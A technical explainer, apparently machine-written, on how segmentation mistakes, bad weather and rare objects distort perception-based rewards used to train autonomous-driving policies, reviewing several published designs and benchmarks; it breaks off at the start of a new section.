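# How segmentation errors and rare events corrupt learned driving rewards

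## How a driving reward is computed from camera images

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its actions. After each action, the software receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and it adjusts itself to choose the kinds of actions that earned high rewards more often. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called the policy. A driving policy typically takes in a camera image or a map of the surroundings and outputs a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake, many times a second. It learns to stop for pedestrians only if stopping earns more reward in training than driving on, because nobody programs that behavior directly.

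Computing a reward is easy in a driving simulator, because the program stores the position and speed of every car and person. A recording from a real car has only images, a speed reading and perhaps an accelerometer trace, with no labels marking which moments are dangerous. Some researchers therefore use a vision model to turn each image into a description of the scene, and a formula to turn that description into a score. This score is a perception-based reward. It makes ordinary driving footage usable for training, but any mistake by the vision model can affect the policy. If the model labels a pedestrian as road surface, the formula rewards speed as if the road were empty, and the policy learns from that reward.

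### From one frame to one number

A car approaches a zebra crossing at 30 km/h as a person steps off the kerb. The front camera records a frame, which is a grid of brightness values. A semantic segmentation model then assigns every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, pavement, vehicle or pedestrian. Its output, called a mask, is a grid of these class labels. The person may take up a few hundred pixels of the mask, or a few dozen. Some systems work instead from a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the car's surroundings, because lanes and gaps are easier to read from above.

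The reward formula uses the mask or the map to determine whether there is a pedestrian, whether the pedestrian is on the road, and how far away the pedestrian is. It combines this information with the car's speed and returns a number, the reward. For this frame, a sensible formula returns a negative reward. The training program stores the image, the action and the reward together, and over many thousands of such records it shifts the policy towards actions that scored well.

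In symbols, let $s$ be the real scene, $a$ the action, $x$ the camera image of the scene, $f$ the vision model, and $v$ the speed from the car's own instruments. Then

$$r_{\text{true}} = R(s, a), \qquad r_{\text{observed}} = \hat{R}(f(x), v, a).$$

The true reward is the score the designers would give if they knew the real scene. The observed reward is the score the learner receives. Only the true reward depends directly on the scene. Any information the observed reward contains about the person at the crossing must come through $f$.

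The computed reward can be too high or too low for the true situation. A false-safe error gives a dangerous state the reward of a safe one, often because the vision model missed an object. It is one kind of false positive reward, the literature's broader term for any reward that the true situation did not merit. A false-alarm error is the reverse. For example, the mask marks a poster of a pedestrian as a real pedestrian, and the policy loses reward for driving normally.

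A privileged reward, by contrast, is computed from a simulator's exact record of positions and collisions, without a vision model. Much of the research below uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that can report a collision or the distance to a pedestrian without an image. A privileged reward removes the errors of $f$, but it can still differ from the true reward because the formula itself may be wrong. If the designers forgot to penalise driving on the pavement, for example, the reward will not penalise it even though the simulator records exactly where the pavement is. The true reward is an ideal that nobody has written down, so experiments usually have to use a privileged reward in its place.

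It is therefore worth checking which parts of a published design's reward came from a vision model during the tests and which came from the simulator. Often the reward used both.

### A mask that switches between two payments

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward for a car approaching an occluded pedestrian crossing, with a segmentation mask as a direct input. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded driving and does not drive during training. Public datasets of real driving are plentiful but lack meaningful rewards, so the paper aims to add rewards to existing recordings. The policy controls only speed. It outputs one number between −1 and 1, where positive values open the throttle and negative values brake.

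The computation starts with a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. A U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it at full resolution, gives each pixel a probability for each of 28 classes. CARLA has only 27 classes because it groups zebra crossings with other road markings, so the method adds a separate class for them. It then derives three risk factors from the resulting segmentation mask.

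The first is pedestrian presence. For each pedestrian in the mask, the method examines ten neighbouring pixels along the figure's border and assumes the person is standing on the road or the pavement, whichever class has more of those pixels. It rates a pedestrian on the road as high risk and one on the pavement as low risk. If several pedestrians are in view, it uses the highest value.

The second factor is the zebra crossing. If the mask contains both a crossing and many vehicle pixels, the method treats the crossing as hidden behind traffic and assigns a medium risk. A crossing in plain view gets a low risk.

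The third is a short memory. Ten cells record whether the mask contained a pedestrian at each of the last ten time steps. When the previous step had one and the current step has none, the method registers a medium risk, on the reasoning that the person may have walked behind something and may come out again. (It would react in the same way if the segmentation model had simply dropped the pedestrian for one frame, which is a small accidental safeguard. It looks back only one step, so a second missed frame in a row no longer triggers it.)

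The three values add up to a total risk $F_t = F_p + F_c + F_h$. A scaled sigmoid, an S-shaped function, squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1, and a cut-off of 0.75 turns that value into a switch $c_t$:

$$c_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma(F_t) > 0.75, \qquad c_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

An ordinary sigmoid reaches 0.75 at a total of about 1.1, so a pedestrian on the road, worth 1, would fall just short alone. The scaling changes the total needed to reach 0.75. In the one trajectory that Asodia and colleagues plot in detail, a crossing hidden by a van contributes 0.5 and a pedestrian on the road contributes 1, and together they raise the value above 0.75.

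The switch then selects which of two payments applies:

$$g_{\text{safe}} = -c_t \left( \eta\, k_t + \frac{\zeta\, v_t^2}{\epsilon + d_t} \right)$$

$$g_{\text{efficient}} = (1 - c_t)\, \mu\, v_t$$

$$g_{\text{smooth}} = -\xi\,(v_t - v_{t+1})^2$$

The final reward is the sum of the three terms. Here $v_t$ is the speed, $d_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian, and $k_t$ is 1 if the car has hit the pedestrian ($d_t = 0$) and 0 otherwise. The weights $\zeta$, $\eta$, $\mu$ and $\xi$ are positive, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. With the switch on, the car is penalized for speed near a pedestrian. This penalty quadruples when the speed doubles and roughly doubles when the distance halves, and a collision adds a fixed penalty. With the switch off, neither penalty applies, and the car earns reward in proportion to its speed. The smoothness term, a small penalty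 for jerky driving, applies in both cases.

A single yes-or-no value, computed from pixel counts, determines whether speed raises or lowers the car's reward. A later section covers how much a given pixel error distorts the reward through this value.

Vision can enter a second time, through the distance. On real footage there is no simulator to ask, and Asodia and colleagues suggest estimating $d_t$ from the height of the pedestrian in the image with the standard pinhole-camera relation

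$$D = \frac{H \cdot f_c}{h},$$

where $H$ is the person's actual height, $f_c$ the focal length of the camera and $h$ the height of the figure in the image. For a person 1.7 m tall who fills 85 pixels, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this gives 20 m (the figures are only an illustration). The relation needs an assumed body height, which is wrong for children, and it needs the whole figure, which is unavailable when a parked van hides the legs.

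The published CARLA test used a fair amount of real vision, with qualifications. The U-Net was trained on 20,000 rendered images with the simulator's exact labels, and its predicted masks were then used to label 22,101 samples from 100 recorded episodes. Because the network predicted these masks, they can contain real mistakes. But it predicted them from the same kind of synthetic image it had trained on, and in a simulator the pedestrian distance can be taken directly from the record. The CARLA result is therefore a test of a partly privileged reward with a vision-based switch.

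For real images, Asodia and colleagues took 1,315 samples from the Audi Autonomous Driving Dataset (A2D2), choosing sequences with pedestrians crossing. One person went through them and set the switch by hand, marking every frame in which the car should yield or take care. The same reward formula then ran on both versions of the switch. At first sight the two look alike: the method flagged 341 frames as unsafe and the annotator 318, and the two reward distributions have nearly the same median. They were mostly not the same frames. Of the 318 that the annotator called unsafe, the method agreed on 28.9 per cent. It also flagged 235 frames that the annotator had passed as safe. (The published counts do not quite reconcile, since 28.9 per cent of 318 is 92, and 92 plus 235 makes 327 flagged frames, but the discrepancy is too small to change the picture.)

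In one frame where the method and the annotator disagreed, the method flagged a pedestrian almost hidden by a road sign, whom the annotator had overlooked. In another, it labelled the scene safe although a pedestrian was crossing the road in full view. Asodia and colleagues suspect that the mix of road and road-marking pixels at the person's feet caused the counting rule to fail. If they are right, the mask in that frame may have been accurate, and the false-safe error came from a rule that did not treat painted road as road. The A2D2 dataset includes annotated masks, and the paper does not make clear whether the rewards were computed from those or from a network's predictions. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it used a single annotator and a small sample, and the 28.9 per cent figure is not a measurement of segmentation error.

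### Scoring an image against a sentence

A risk rule based on pixel counts can respond only to what its designers thought to count. Many researchers would rather ask a general model whether the scene looks safe. This is attractive even in a simulator, where an exact record is available. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *VLM-RL* that good driving rests on tacit knowledge that is hard to put into a formula, and that hand-built sums of speed bonuses and collision penalties take much trial and error to balance. A later paper from the same group gives the example of a pedestrian standing on the pavement and another stepping off it. Both may be equally far from the car, so a distance-based term gives them the same score, although they call for quite different driving.

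They use CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a model that relates images to text. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for sentences. Both were trained on a very large set of captioned pictures to output vectors in a shared space, so that the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, written $\text{sim}$ below, measures how well a sentence fits an image.

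VLM-RL uses two fixed sentences. The good one is "the road is clear with no car accidents", the bad one "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The raw score of an image is the weighted difference

$$R_{\text{CLG}} = \alpha\,\text{sim}(x, \text{good}) - \beta\,\text{sim}(x, \text{bad}), \qquad \alpha = \beta = 0.5.$$

CLG stands for contrasting language goal. Earlier work had used only a description of what to avoid. Huang and colleagues reasoned that this gives a driver no incentive to go anywhere.

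The raw score does not go to the learner as it is. The system clips it to the range from −0.03 to 0 and stretches that range to run from 0 to 1:

$$r' = \frac{\text{clip}(R_{\text{CLG}}, -0.03, 0) + 0.03}{0.03}.$$

This value sets a target speed, $v_{\text{target}} = r' \cdot v_{\max}$, and the car earns reward for matching it:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{v_{\max}}.$$

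Three more factors, each between 0 and 1, multiply the result: how close the car is to the centre of its lane, how closely its heading follows the road, and how steadily it holds its position. The learner receives a weighted version of this product plus a sparse reward for completing the task.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an image has similarity 0.20 to the good sentence and 0.22 to the bad one. The raw score is −0.01, which rescales to two thirds, so the reward favours driving at two thirds of top speed. A car at that speed earns the full 1 from the speed factor, and a stationary car earns one third. CLIP sets the speed that the scene appears to permit rather than rating the driving itself, and the vehicle's instruments supply the other inputs to the reward.

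Descriptions of CLIP's input conflict. The set-up says CLIP reads resized CARLA camera images, but the worked example of a side collision shows a sequence of bird's-eye views, and the group's later paper also describes the method as working on single bird's-eye-view frames. Either way, a real vision-language model produced the score from clean, simulated images in which the only other road users were 20 vehicles, with no pedestrians or cyclists. The top-down map that the policy takes as input doesn't come from a segmentation model either. The tests therefore do not show how a mislabelled pedestrian would affect this reward.

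Huang and colleagues plotted the raw score through a side collision for four sizes of CLIP. The largest version's score dropped sharply, to about −0.14, while the cars were in contact. The smallest version's score stayed around −0.02 throughout, so it was not a reliable judge of this collision. In another sequence, the car ran off the road, and the similarity to both sentences fell together, which left the difference almost flat. This error comes from the formula. The sentences mention only collisions, so even a perfect vision model using them would also miss the car leaving the road. The lane and heading factors were added for this reason.

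*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a larger gap of the same kind. Two sentences about colliding cars do not cover a person stepping into the road, and a single frame does not show which way anyone is moving. The newer system keeps the old score as its static reward, now computed explicitly from the bird's-eye view with the same two sentences. It adds a dynamic reward, which uses a larger and slower model when something in view seems to warrant it.

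The system runs YOLOv8, a fast object detector, on the front camera image to decide whether to consult the larger model. A gate $g_t$ is 1 if YOLOv8 detects at least one object from a list of eleven classes, and 0 otherwise. The classes are person, bicycle, motorcycle and eight animals, including zebra and giraffe. The list includes the animals because the detector already recognizes them and the team wanted some cover for unusual hazards. Cars are not on the list because the static score is meant to handle them.

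With the gate open, a general vision-language model named Qwen3-VL receives a short run of recent frames together with the detected objects and writes a sentence about the current risk, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The team gives it ten standard descriptions to draw on, though it may compose others. CLIP then compares the camera image with that sentence:

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = g_t \left( \alpha\,\text{sim}(x_{\text{cam}}, \text{good}) - \beta\,\text{sim}(x_{\text{cam}}, \text{risk}_t) \right).$$

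The sum of the static and dynamic rewards goes through the same kind of clipping and stretching, with limits of around −0.1 and 0.2. As before, the result sets a desired speed, and the reward is a product that includes lane, heading and stability factors. If the car collides, a large fixed penalty replaces the whole expression.

An open gate only adds a second comparison to the sum; it does not itself impose a penalty. The desired speed falls if CLIP scores the risk sentence as a sufficiently better match for the image than the sentence about a clear road. Even when the detection and the description are correct, the signal can still be weak if CLIP scores both sentences as only moderate matches.

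A closed gate has a simpler effect. When YOLOv8 misses the pedestrian, the dynamic term is zero and the score falls back on the static one, with its two sentences about car accidents. Huang and colleagues present this as graceful degradation, and name occlusion, bad weather and unfamiliar surroundings as conditions in which the detector may fail. They also prove a bound. If the detector catches a share $\rho$ of the safety-critical states, then the gated signal retains on average at least the share $\rho$ of the ungated one:

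$$\mathbb{E}(g \cdot R_{\text{LVLM}}) \ \ge\ \rho\ \mathbb{E}(R_{\text{LVLM}}).$$

The proof assumes that the signal is never negative in critical states, and that its average over the critical states the detector catches is at least as high as its average over all critical states. The second assumption matters more. It would hold if the detector's misses were random, but fail if the detector mostly missed the people who matter most, such as those emerging from behind a van at dusk. The paper lists occlusion as a failure condition, so this assumption is risky.

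In its tests, DriveVLM-RL mixed exact simulator data and camera images more thoroughly than any other design here. The static reward used a bird's-eye view drawn from CARLA's exact labels, so segmentation errors could not affect it. YOLOv8, Qwen3-VL and CLIP ran on rendered camera images and could make mistakes. The collision penalty used privileged simulator information, though one experiment removed it. The policy received the exact bird's-eye view in both training and evaluation. Traffic was more varied than in the earlier study, with 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles added to the 20 vehicles. The most computationally demanding model ran only during training, at about one annotation per second. The finished policy drives without computing the reward, which makes it faster, but any reward errors have already affected the policy by then, and nothing in the deployed system recomputes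 the reward to reveal them.

### Scoring video of a future that has not happened

The rewards described so far rate the present frame, while *Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) rates several possible futures and chooses between them. Its system, Drive-WM, is a world model, a network that takes the current camera images and a proposed movement of the car, then generates video of what the cameras would record next. It covers all six of the vehicle's cameras and builds on the image-generation technique behind Stable Diffusion.

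An existing planner first proposes candidate trajectories, one each for going straight, turning left and turning right. Drive-WM generates a future video for every candidate. Two perception models then process the generated frames. One is a detector that places other road users in three-dimensional space, and the other predicts the map, meaning kerbs, lane lines and the like. Their outputs feed two scores. The object reward grows with the distance to other road users, both ahead and to the side. The map reward favours keeping clear of the kerb and staying consistent with the centre line of the lane. The total is their product,

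$$R = R_{\text{object}} \times R_{\text{map}},$$

and the system picks the trajectory with the highest total, moves one step along it, and repeats. The candidate futures branch like a tree.

Since the total is a product, a trajectory that scores near zero on one factor cannot make up for it on the other. Wang and colleagues took the formula from traditional planners but, unusually, apply it to video generated by a world model. Errors can therefore enter at two points. The detector can miss a pedestrian who is in the generated video, as it can with any image, or the world model can leave the pedestrian out, in which case even a flawless detector reports an empty road.

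The paper's figures show that perception models recover noticeably less from generated frames than from real ones. On real footage from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, an object detector reached a mean average precision (a standard detection score, where higher is better) of 37.8. On video that Drive-WM generated to match the same layouts, it reached 20.7. The map prediction score fell from 59.3 to 37.7. This test checked whether generated video followed a given scene layout, whereas the planner conditions video on the car's movements. It also used a different object detector from the reward's. The drop in scores reflects both sources of error, and the test doesn't separate them.

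Of the designs examined so far, this is the only one whose main test started from real camera images and used no simulator. The object and map scores came from real perception output, though on generated pictures. The test was also easier because it was open-loop, meaning that the system chose trajectories for recorded scenes but never controlled a car, even in simulation. Wang and colleagues compared its choices with what the human driver had done and where the other road users had been. The average collision rate was 0.93 per cent when the command was chosen at random, 0.26 per cent when it was chosen by the combined reward, and 0.22 per cent when the correct command was supplied. The image-based score therefore achieved most of the possible improvement from picking the right one of three commands. Wang and colleagues did not use the score to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so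 the experiment does not show what would happen if a learner had thousands of attempts to find the score's weak spots.

Wang and colleagues also see a use for rewards computed from pixels in scenes that do not fit the boxes and lines a detector outputs, such as spray from a sprinkler or a broken road surface. They suggest that a general model such as GPT-4V could judge these scenes directly.

### Scorers that learn from other scores

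In each of these designs, a person wrote the final formula that turns a description into a number. A learned scorer replaces that formula too. Researchers collect situations with known scores, and a model uses them to predict the score of a new situation, so its predictions depend on where the known scores came from.

Asodia and colleagues tested VideoLLaMA3, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, as an alternative to their own mask-based method. They gave it a short sequence of front-camera frames, the car's current state, and the three most similar situations from a reference collection, each with its reward. They asked it for a reward between −1 and 1 and a sentence or two of reasoning. The reference rewards came from CARLA, so the model was imitating a privileged reward from three examples at a time. It separated clearly safe frames from clearly dangerous ones, but its rewards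 for the dangerous frames clustered around −0.50, −0.85 and −0.95, with little in between. It also took about 60 hours to label a dataset that the mask-based method labeled in half an hour. The team recommends using such models to compare whole trajectories, not to assign frame-by-frame rewards.

On real driving data, the reference scores have to come from another source, and *IRL-VLA* (Jiang et al., 2025) uses the NAVSIM benchmark. It trains a network, called a reward world model, to take camera images and a proposed trajectory and predict the scores NAVSIM would give. It then trains the driving policy against those predictions. NAVSIM (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2024) tests a proposed trajectory against a few seconds of recorded traffic. In its original form, the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The benchmark computes whether the car would have caused a collision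 or left the drivable area, and multiplies those results by an average of scores for progress, safe headway and comfort.

NAVSIM's scoring resembles a privileged reward for the real world because it uses no images, only boxes that mark where every car and person was. However, an automatic perception system produced those boxes from sensor recordings, since there was too much traffic to label by hand. The recordings come from nuPlan, a dataset with more than a thousand hours of driving that Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues presented in 2021.

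Unlike a model in a moving car, that system did not have to run in real time, and it could use later moments of a recording to determine what was there in earlier ones. It presumably makes fewer perception mistakes than an on-board detector, but it still makes some. If it missed a pedestrian, NAVSIM has no box to test against and counts a trajectory straight through that person as collision-free. A scorer trained on NAVSIM's scores then gets real camera images in which the pedestrian may be plainly visible, paired with a target score computed as if the path were clear.

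## What segmentation models get wrong on the road

A reward formula can penalise speed near a pedestrian only if the vision model has labelled the pedestrian. Segmentation models usually label a nearby pedestrian correctly in daylight. Their mistakes cluster along outlines, between surfaces that look alike, at long range, in bad weather, and on objects they have no label for. This clustering matters because training averages over many thousands of frames, so random errors partly cancel out, but an error that recurs whenever snow covers the kerb distorts the reward in the same direction every time.

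Most of the models below were trained on Cityscapes, a public set of street images taken by day in clear weather. Annotators labeled almost every pixel with one of 19 classes. "Person" and "rider" are separate classes, so a cyclist is labeled as a "rider" on a "bicycle".

### Where the mask goes wrong

The mildest error is an outline in slightly the wrong place. Many current networks cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and compute class scores for each patch. The winning team in BRAVO, a 2024 competition on the reliability of driving segmentation, used a simple final layer that scored each patch and then interpolated the scores back to full resolution. This process can easily shift an edge by a few pixels. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8-pixel patches captured finer detail but required more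 computation. With the illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels from the previous section, a person half a metre wide and 40 m away is about 12 pixels across, narrower than one 16-pixel patch.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the predicted mask for a class matches the true one. It is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. If a predicted outline runs one pixel too far in on every side, a figure of 12 by 42 pixels has an IoU of 79 per cent, while one of 100 by 340 pixels has 97 per cent. Boundary errors occur at nearly every edge and vary in direction, so they are the closest of the errors here to random noise. They hardly matter for a large figure, but the rule by Asodia and colleagues inspects only the pixels around a pedestrian's border, which are the least reliable part of the mask.

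Confusion between classes is far less random. Road and pavement often have the same colour and texture, and the kerb between them may be worn, wet or buried. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports failure cases in which its model, SIFR, labelled drivable road as pavement where the two surfaces looked similar and had no clear kerb between them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, explain that surfaces such as road and sky have no distinctive shape, so a network has to rely on texture, which weather alters. Rain makes pavement look like road, and snow makes it look like open ground. In fog and snow, even a model built on DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision network, confused sky with road. Because these errors come from the scene, the same street in the same weather will tend to produce the same mistake.

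Small and distant people can disappear from the mask altogether. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, trained a separate copy of one network for each of four conditions. The IoU for people was 78.2 in snow and 53.5 in fog. They attribute the low fog score, with a "probably", to the combination of weak contrast and the few pixels that a distant person occupies. (The foggy and snowy images show different streets, so some of the gap may come from how far away the people were.)

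Human annotators miss such people too. For *MUSES* (Brödermann and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 2,500 driving scenes, annotators first labelled each scene from the camera image alone, then revised the labels using brightened images, neighbouring video frames, other sensors and a clear-weather recording of the same place. The revised labels contained about one and a half times as many individual objects. One model scored 58.0 against the first-pass labels and 46.9 against the revised ones. Labels made from single images can therefore make a model look better than it is, because the model isn't penalised for missing objects that the annotators also missed.

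Labels can also flicker, so that a pedestrian is labelled in one frame, missed in the next and then labelled again. A model that processes each image separately cannot use earlier frames to prevent this. When the scores for "person" and "building" are nearly equal, a small change in light or viewing angle is enough to swap them. The frame in which a label drops out is close to random, but dropouts are most likely for people who are distant, dim or half hidden, because their scores are most often nearly tied. Standard benchmarks give little information about flicker. In ACDC, for instance, annotated images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

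The last kind of error arises because the list of classes is limited. An ordinary segmentation model must give every pixel one of its 19 labels, even if the pixel belongs to a fallen ladder or a deer. It picks the label that scores highest, which may well be "road" for a low, grey object on the carriageway. According to the MUSES annotation rules, the 19 classes do not include wheelchairs either. A model may label a person in a wheelchair correctly, but its training does not ensure this, and it will tend to give similar objects the same label.

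### What the average score hides

Papers usually summarise all this in a single number, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_c$ the number it should have assigned to it but did not. With $K$ classes,

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \text{IoU}_c.$$

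Mean IoU (mIoU) gives every class equal weight, so pedestrians count as much as sky. This is fairer than counting correct pixels, but with 19 classes no single class can change the score much. If pedestrian IoU falls from 80 to 40 per cent and nothing else changes, mIoU drops by $40/19$, or about 2.1 points. Researchers in this field routinely report gains of that size as progress.

Li and colleagues' method, for example, reached an mIoU of 75.7 on the ACDC test images, 1.9 points above the best earlier result in their comparison. It scored higher on people (77.2 against 72.8) and riders (60.4 against 50.2) but lower on road (90.2 against 94.5), so the mismatched share of the road area nearly doubled, from 5.5 to 9.8 per cent. For a reward that depends on where the road ends, the older model might be the better choice despite its lower average.

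The average across classes can even rank driving conditions in the wrong order. The single-condition networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained had a higher mIoU in fog (68.7) than at night (59.2), but their IoU for the person class was lower in fog (53.5) than at night (67.4). Much of the night-time loss in mIoU came from classes such as sky, vegetation and trucks.

The score for a single class can also hide important errors. Evaluators normally add up the pixels over the whole test set, so a pedestrian 10 m away counts about 25 times as much as one 50 m away. An IoU of about 80 per cent for pedestrians could mean that every outline is off by a pixel, or that the model outlines four people in five perfectly and misses the fifth. Only the second case leaves a person out of the reward. *RAHF-Net* (2026), a system that combines camera and laser data, reports pedestrians separately alongside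 the average because segmentation easily misses small objects. This is an improvement, but the separate score is still based on pixel counts.

Panoptic quality comes closer to counting people because it treats each person as a separate object. A predicted object counts as a match only if its IoU with the real one exceeds 50 per cent. The score is the sum of the matches' IoUs divided by the number of matches plus half the number of missed objects and half the number of false detections. *DGFusion* (2025) reports that a camera-only model on MUSES scored 95.1 for road, 34.0 for person and 19.3 for rider. Imprecise outlines also lower the score, so 34.0 doesn't mean that the model found 34 per cent of the people. But if the matched outlines had an average IoU of 75 per cent (a hypothetical figure), misses and false detections would still have cut the person score by more than half, from 75 to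 34.

Both measures leave out objects outside the class list. ACDC's annotators gave such objects a fallback label, and the evaluation skips those pixels, so a model could label every such obstacle as road without lowering its mIoU.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

ACDC contains 4,006 images from Switzerland, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. It also includes recordings of the same routes in clear daylight, so that annotators could check what was hidden in the bad-weather images. The table gives mIoU by condition, but its 2021 rows are now out of date.

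| Model | Labelled driving images used in training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (tested 2021) | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet (tested 2021) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| REIN (2024) | Cityscapes | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| SIFR (2026) | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

REIN and SIFR build on foundation models, large networks that other teams had already trained on huge general image collections. SIFR combines two of them, CLIP and DINOv2, and trains only its remaining parts on clear-weather streets. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for making segmentation work in new conditions, credits the switch to foundation models with significant gains, and the scores in the table support this. The scores come from separate papers, so small differences between rows mean little,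 but the rise from 46 to 84 in fog is large.

Segmentation at night has improved too, but it remains the weak point. SIFR scores 26 points lower at night than in fog, and it gained only two points over REIN. It also stays below HRNet, an older network that had the advantage of training on labelled night images. Li and colleagues chose a method between these two approaches, training their model on labelled Cityscapes images and on unlabelled ACDC images, for which it generated provisional labels. The 75.7 above came from this set-up, so it isn't directly comparable with SIFR's results. Li and colleagues suspect that their method helps less on very dark nights, when sky and vegetation become hard to tell apart.

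Each ACDC recording covers one adverse condition by design, but real conditions can combine. MUSES includes fog, rain and snow at night. Brödermann and colleagues trained a large version of Mask2Former, a strong model at the time, on Cityscapes and tested it on three datasets. It scored 83.7 on Cityscapes, 65.7 on ACDC and 58.9 on MUSES. The same architecture scored 77.1 on MUSES when trained on MUSES. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the training data, not from information missing from the images.

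Camera images do lack some information at night, though. In a separate test of panoptic quality, a smaller camera-only model scored 49.4 by day and 39.4 at night. Adding laser, radar and an event camera (a sensor that registers changes in brightness) raised the night score to 49.7. Extra sensors also miss objects in bad weather. In fog, 22.3 per cent of the annotated objects returned no laser points.

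Segmentation models can lose accuracy in a new place even without bad weather. SIFR, trained on Cityscapes, scored 78.5 on Mapillary, a worldwide collection of street images, and 67.6 on BDD100K, another varied driving dataset. When trained instead on images from the video game GTA5, it scored 71.3 on Cityscapes, where methods from 2019 scored 32 to 37. The gap between simulated and real images has narrowed a great deal but not closed, and it still affects anyone who trains a segmenter in a simulator and then uses it to label real footage.

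General models that accept class names as text do not avoid these problems. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tested several on ACDC. Seven of the existing methods scored between 44 and 55 for people but between 0.1 and 14.5 for riders. The models appear to have been trained with labels for only seven of the 19 classes, which would mean that they had to identify riders from the class name alone, without labeled examples.

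### Objects outside the class list

To find unfamiliar objects, a segmentation model needs a second output that scores how far its label for each pixel can be trusted. Fishyscapes, an early benchmark for this task, pastes foreign objects into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses real photographs of things that rarely appear on roads. BRAVO included images from SegmentMeIfYouCan, as well as street scenes into which the organisers had inserted synthetic objects from 26 classes.

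BRAVO's entrants used low confidence as the sign of an unknown object. Of the variants the winning team tested, the best detector combined DINOv2 with a more elaborate final stage. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of unknown-object pixels, it also flagged 4.5 per cent of ordinary pixels. In an image of Cityscapes size, that is about 94,000 pixels, far more than a distant pedestrian occupies. The team's official winning version flagged 12.9 per cent. The network's original training mattered a great deal, since a small DINOv2 model flagged 20.2 per cent and a network of the same size with a narrower training history flagged 38.6 per cent. These results are from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

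The variant with the 4.5 per cent result had the highest mIoU of the winning team's models, 78.2, but its confidence scores were poor at separating correct pixels from wrong ones. A confidence threshold that kept 95 per cent of its correct pixels also kept 63.6 per cent of its wrong ones. For the versions with a simple final layer and large DINOv2 networks, the figure was about 38 per cent. A designer who hopes to discard doubtful pixels before computing a reward would choose a different model than a designer who looks only at mIoU.

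Good results in bad weather did not predict good results on strange objects either. The correlation between submissions' scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan and ACDC was close to zero for fog, rain and snow, and 0.37 for night. Vu and colleagues were also surprised that entrants who trained on several driving datasets did no better than those who used Cityscapes alone. Adding similar street images still gives a model few examples of unusual objects, such as ladders on the road.

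### Errors in predicted top-down maps

A bird's-eye view adds an error that a camera mask does not have, which is putting an object in the wrong place. On a flat road, a camera at height $H_c$ with focal length $f_c$ gives the distance to a point on the ground as

$$d = \frac{f_c \cdot H_c}{y},$$

where $y$ is how many pixels the point lies below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 m above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel at a pedestrian's feet moves the person by about 7 cm at a distance of 10 m and by about a metre at 40 m. Learned map predictors use more cues than this formula, but they start from the same pixels. They also have to fill in ground that no camera can see, such as the strip behind a parked van.

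Many of these predictors merge several cameras that face different directions. If one fails, the map loses most of its evidence for a whole sector until the camera recovers. RoboBEV, a 2023 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests for this by blanking out cameras and dropping frames, and also simulates fog, snow, darkness and blur. Models that did well on clean images generally did well on damaged ones too, but the share of accuracy they lost varied considerably between designs. Unless the system also reports the fault, an empty sector looks the same in the map whether the road is clear or the camera has failed. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) imitated such omissions by deleting vehicles from CARLA's exact top-down mask. This shows what a missing car looks like to a driving policy, but not how often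 real predictors miss one.

### Printed patches

People can also cause segmentation errors on purpose. An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised by computer to make a network mislabel the image around it. To a passer-by it looks like an odd poster. In 2022, Nesti and colleagues tested such patches against several driving segmentation models, first inserted digitally into Cityscapes images, then on a billboard in CARLA, and finally on a printed billboard outdoors.

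The digital patches did substantial damage, but the printed one was notably less effective, so the team questioned how much these attacks matter in practice for driving. A real poster appears at changing distances and angles and in uncontrolled light, and printing and photographing it both alter its colours. Later work by the same group found that the disturbance often stayed close to the patch instead of spreading across the image. This suggests that a poster mainly threatens the labels of whatever is next to it, which at a crossing could be a person waiting to step out.

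## How a segmentation error changes the reward

The number of wrong pixels in a mask is a poor guide to how much they distort a reward. Mislabelling part of the sky changes none of the mask-based scores described earlier, but the same number of wrong pixels on a distant pedestrian can turn a penalty into a positive reward. The effect depends on the formula that converts the mask into a score. The published formulas are simple enough to trace an error through by hand, and the calculations below apply them to invented scenes, using invented round numbers for the weights.

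### A missed pedestrian and the safety switch

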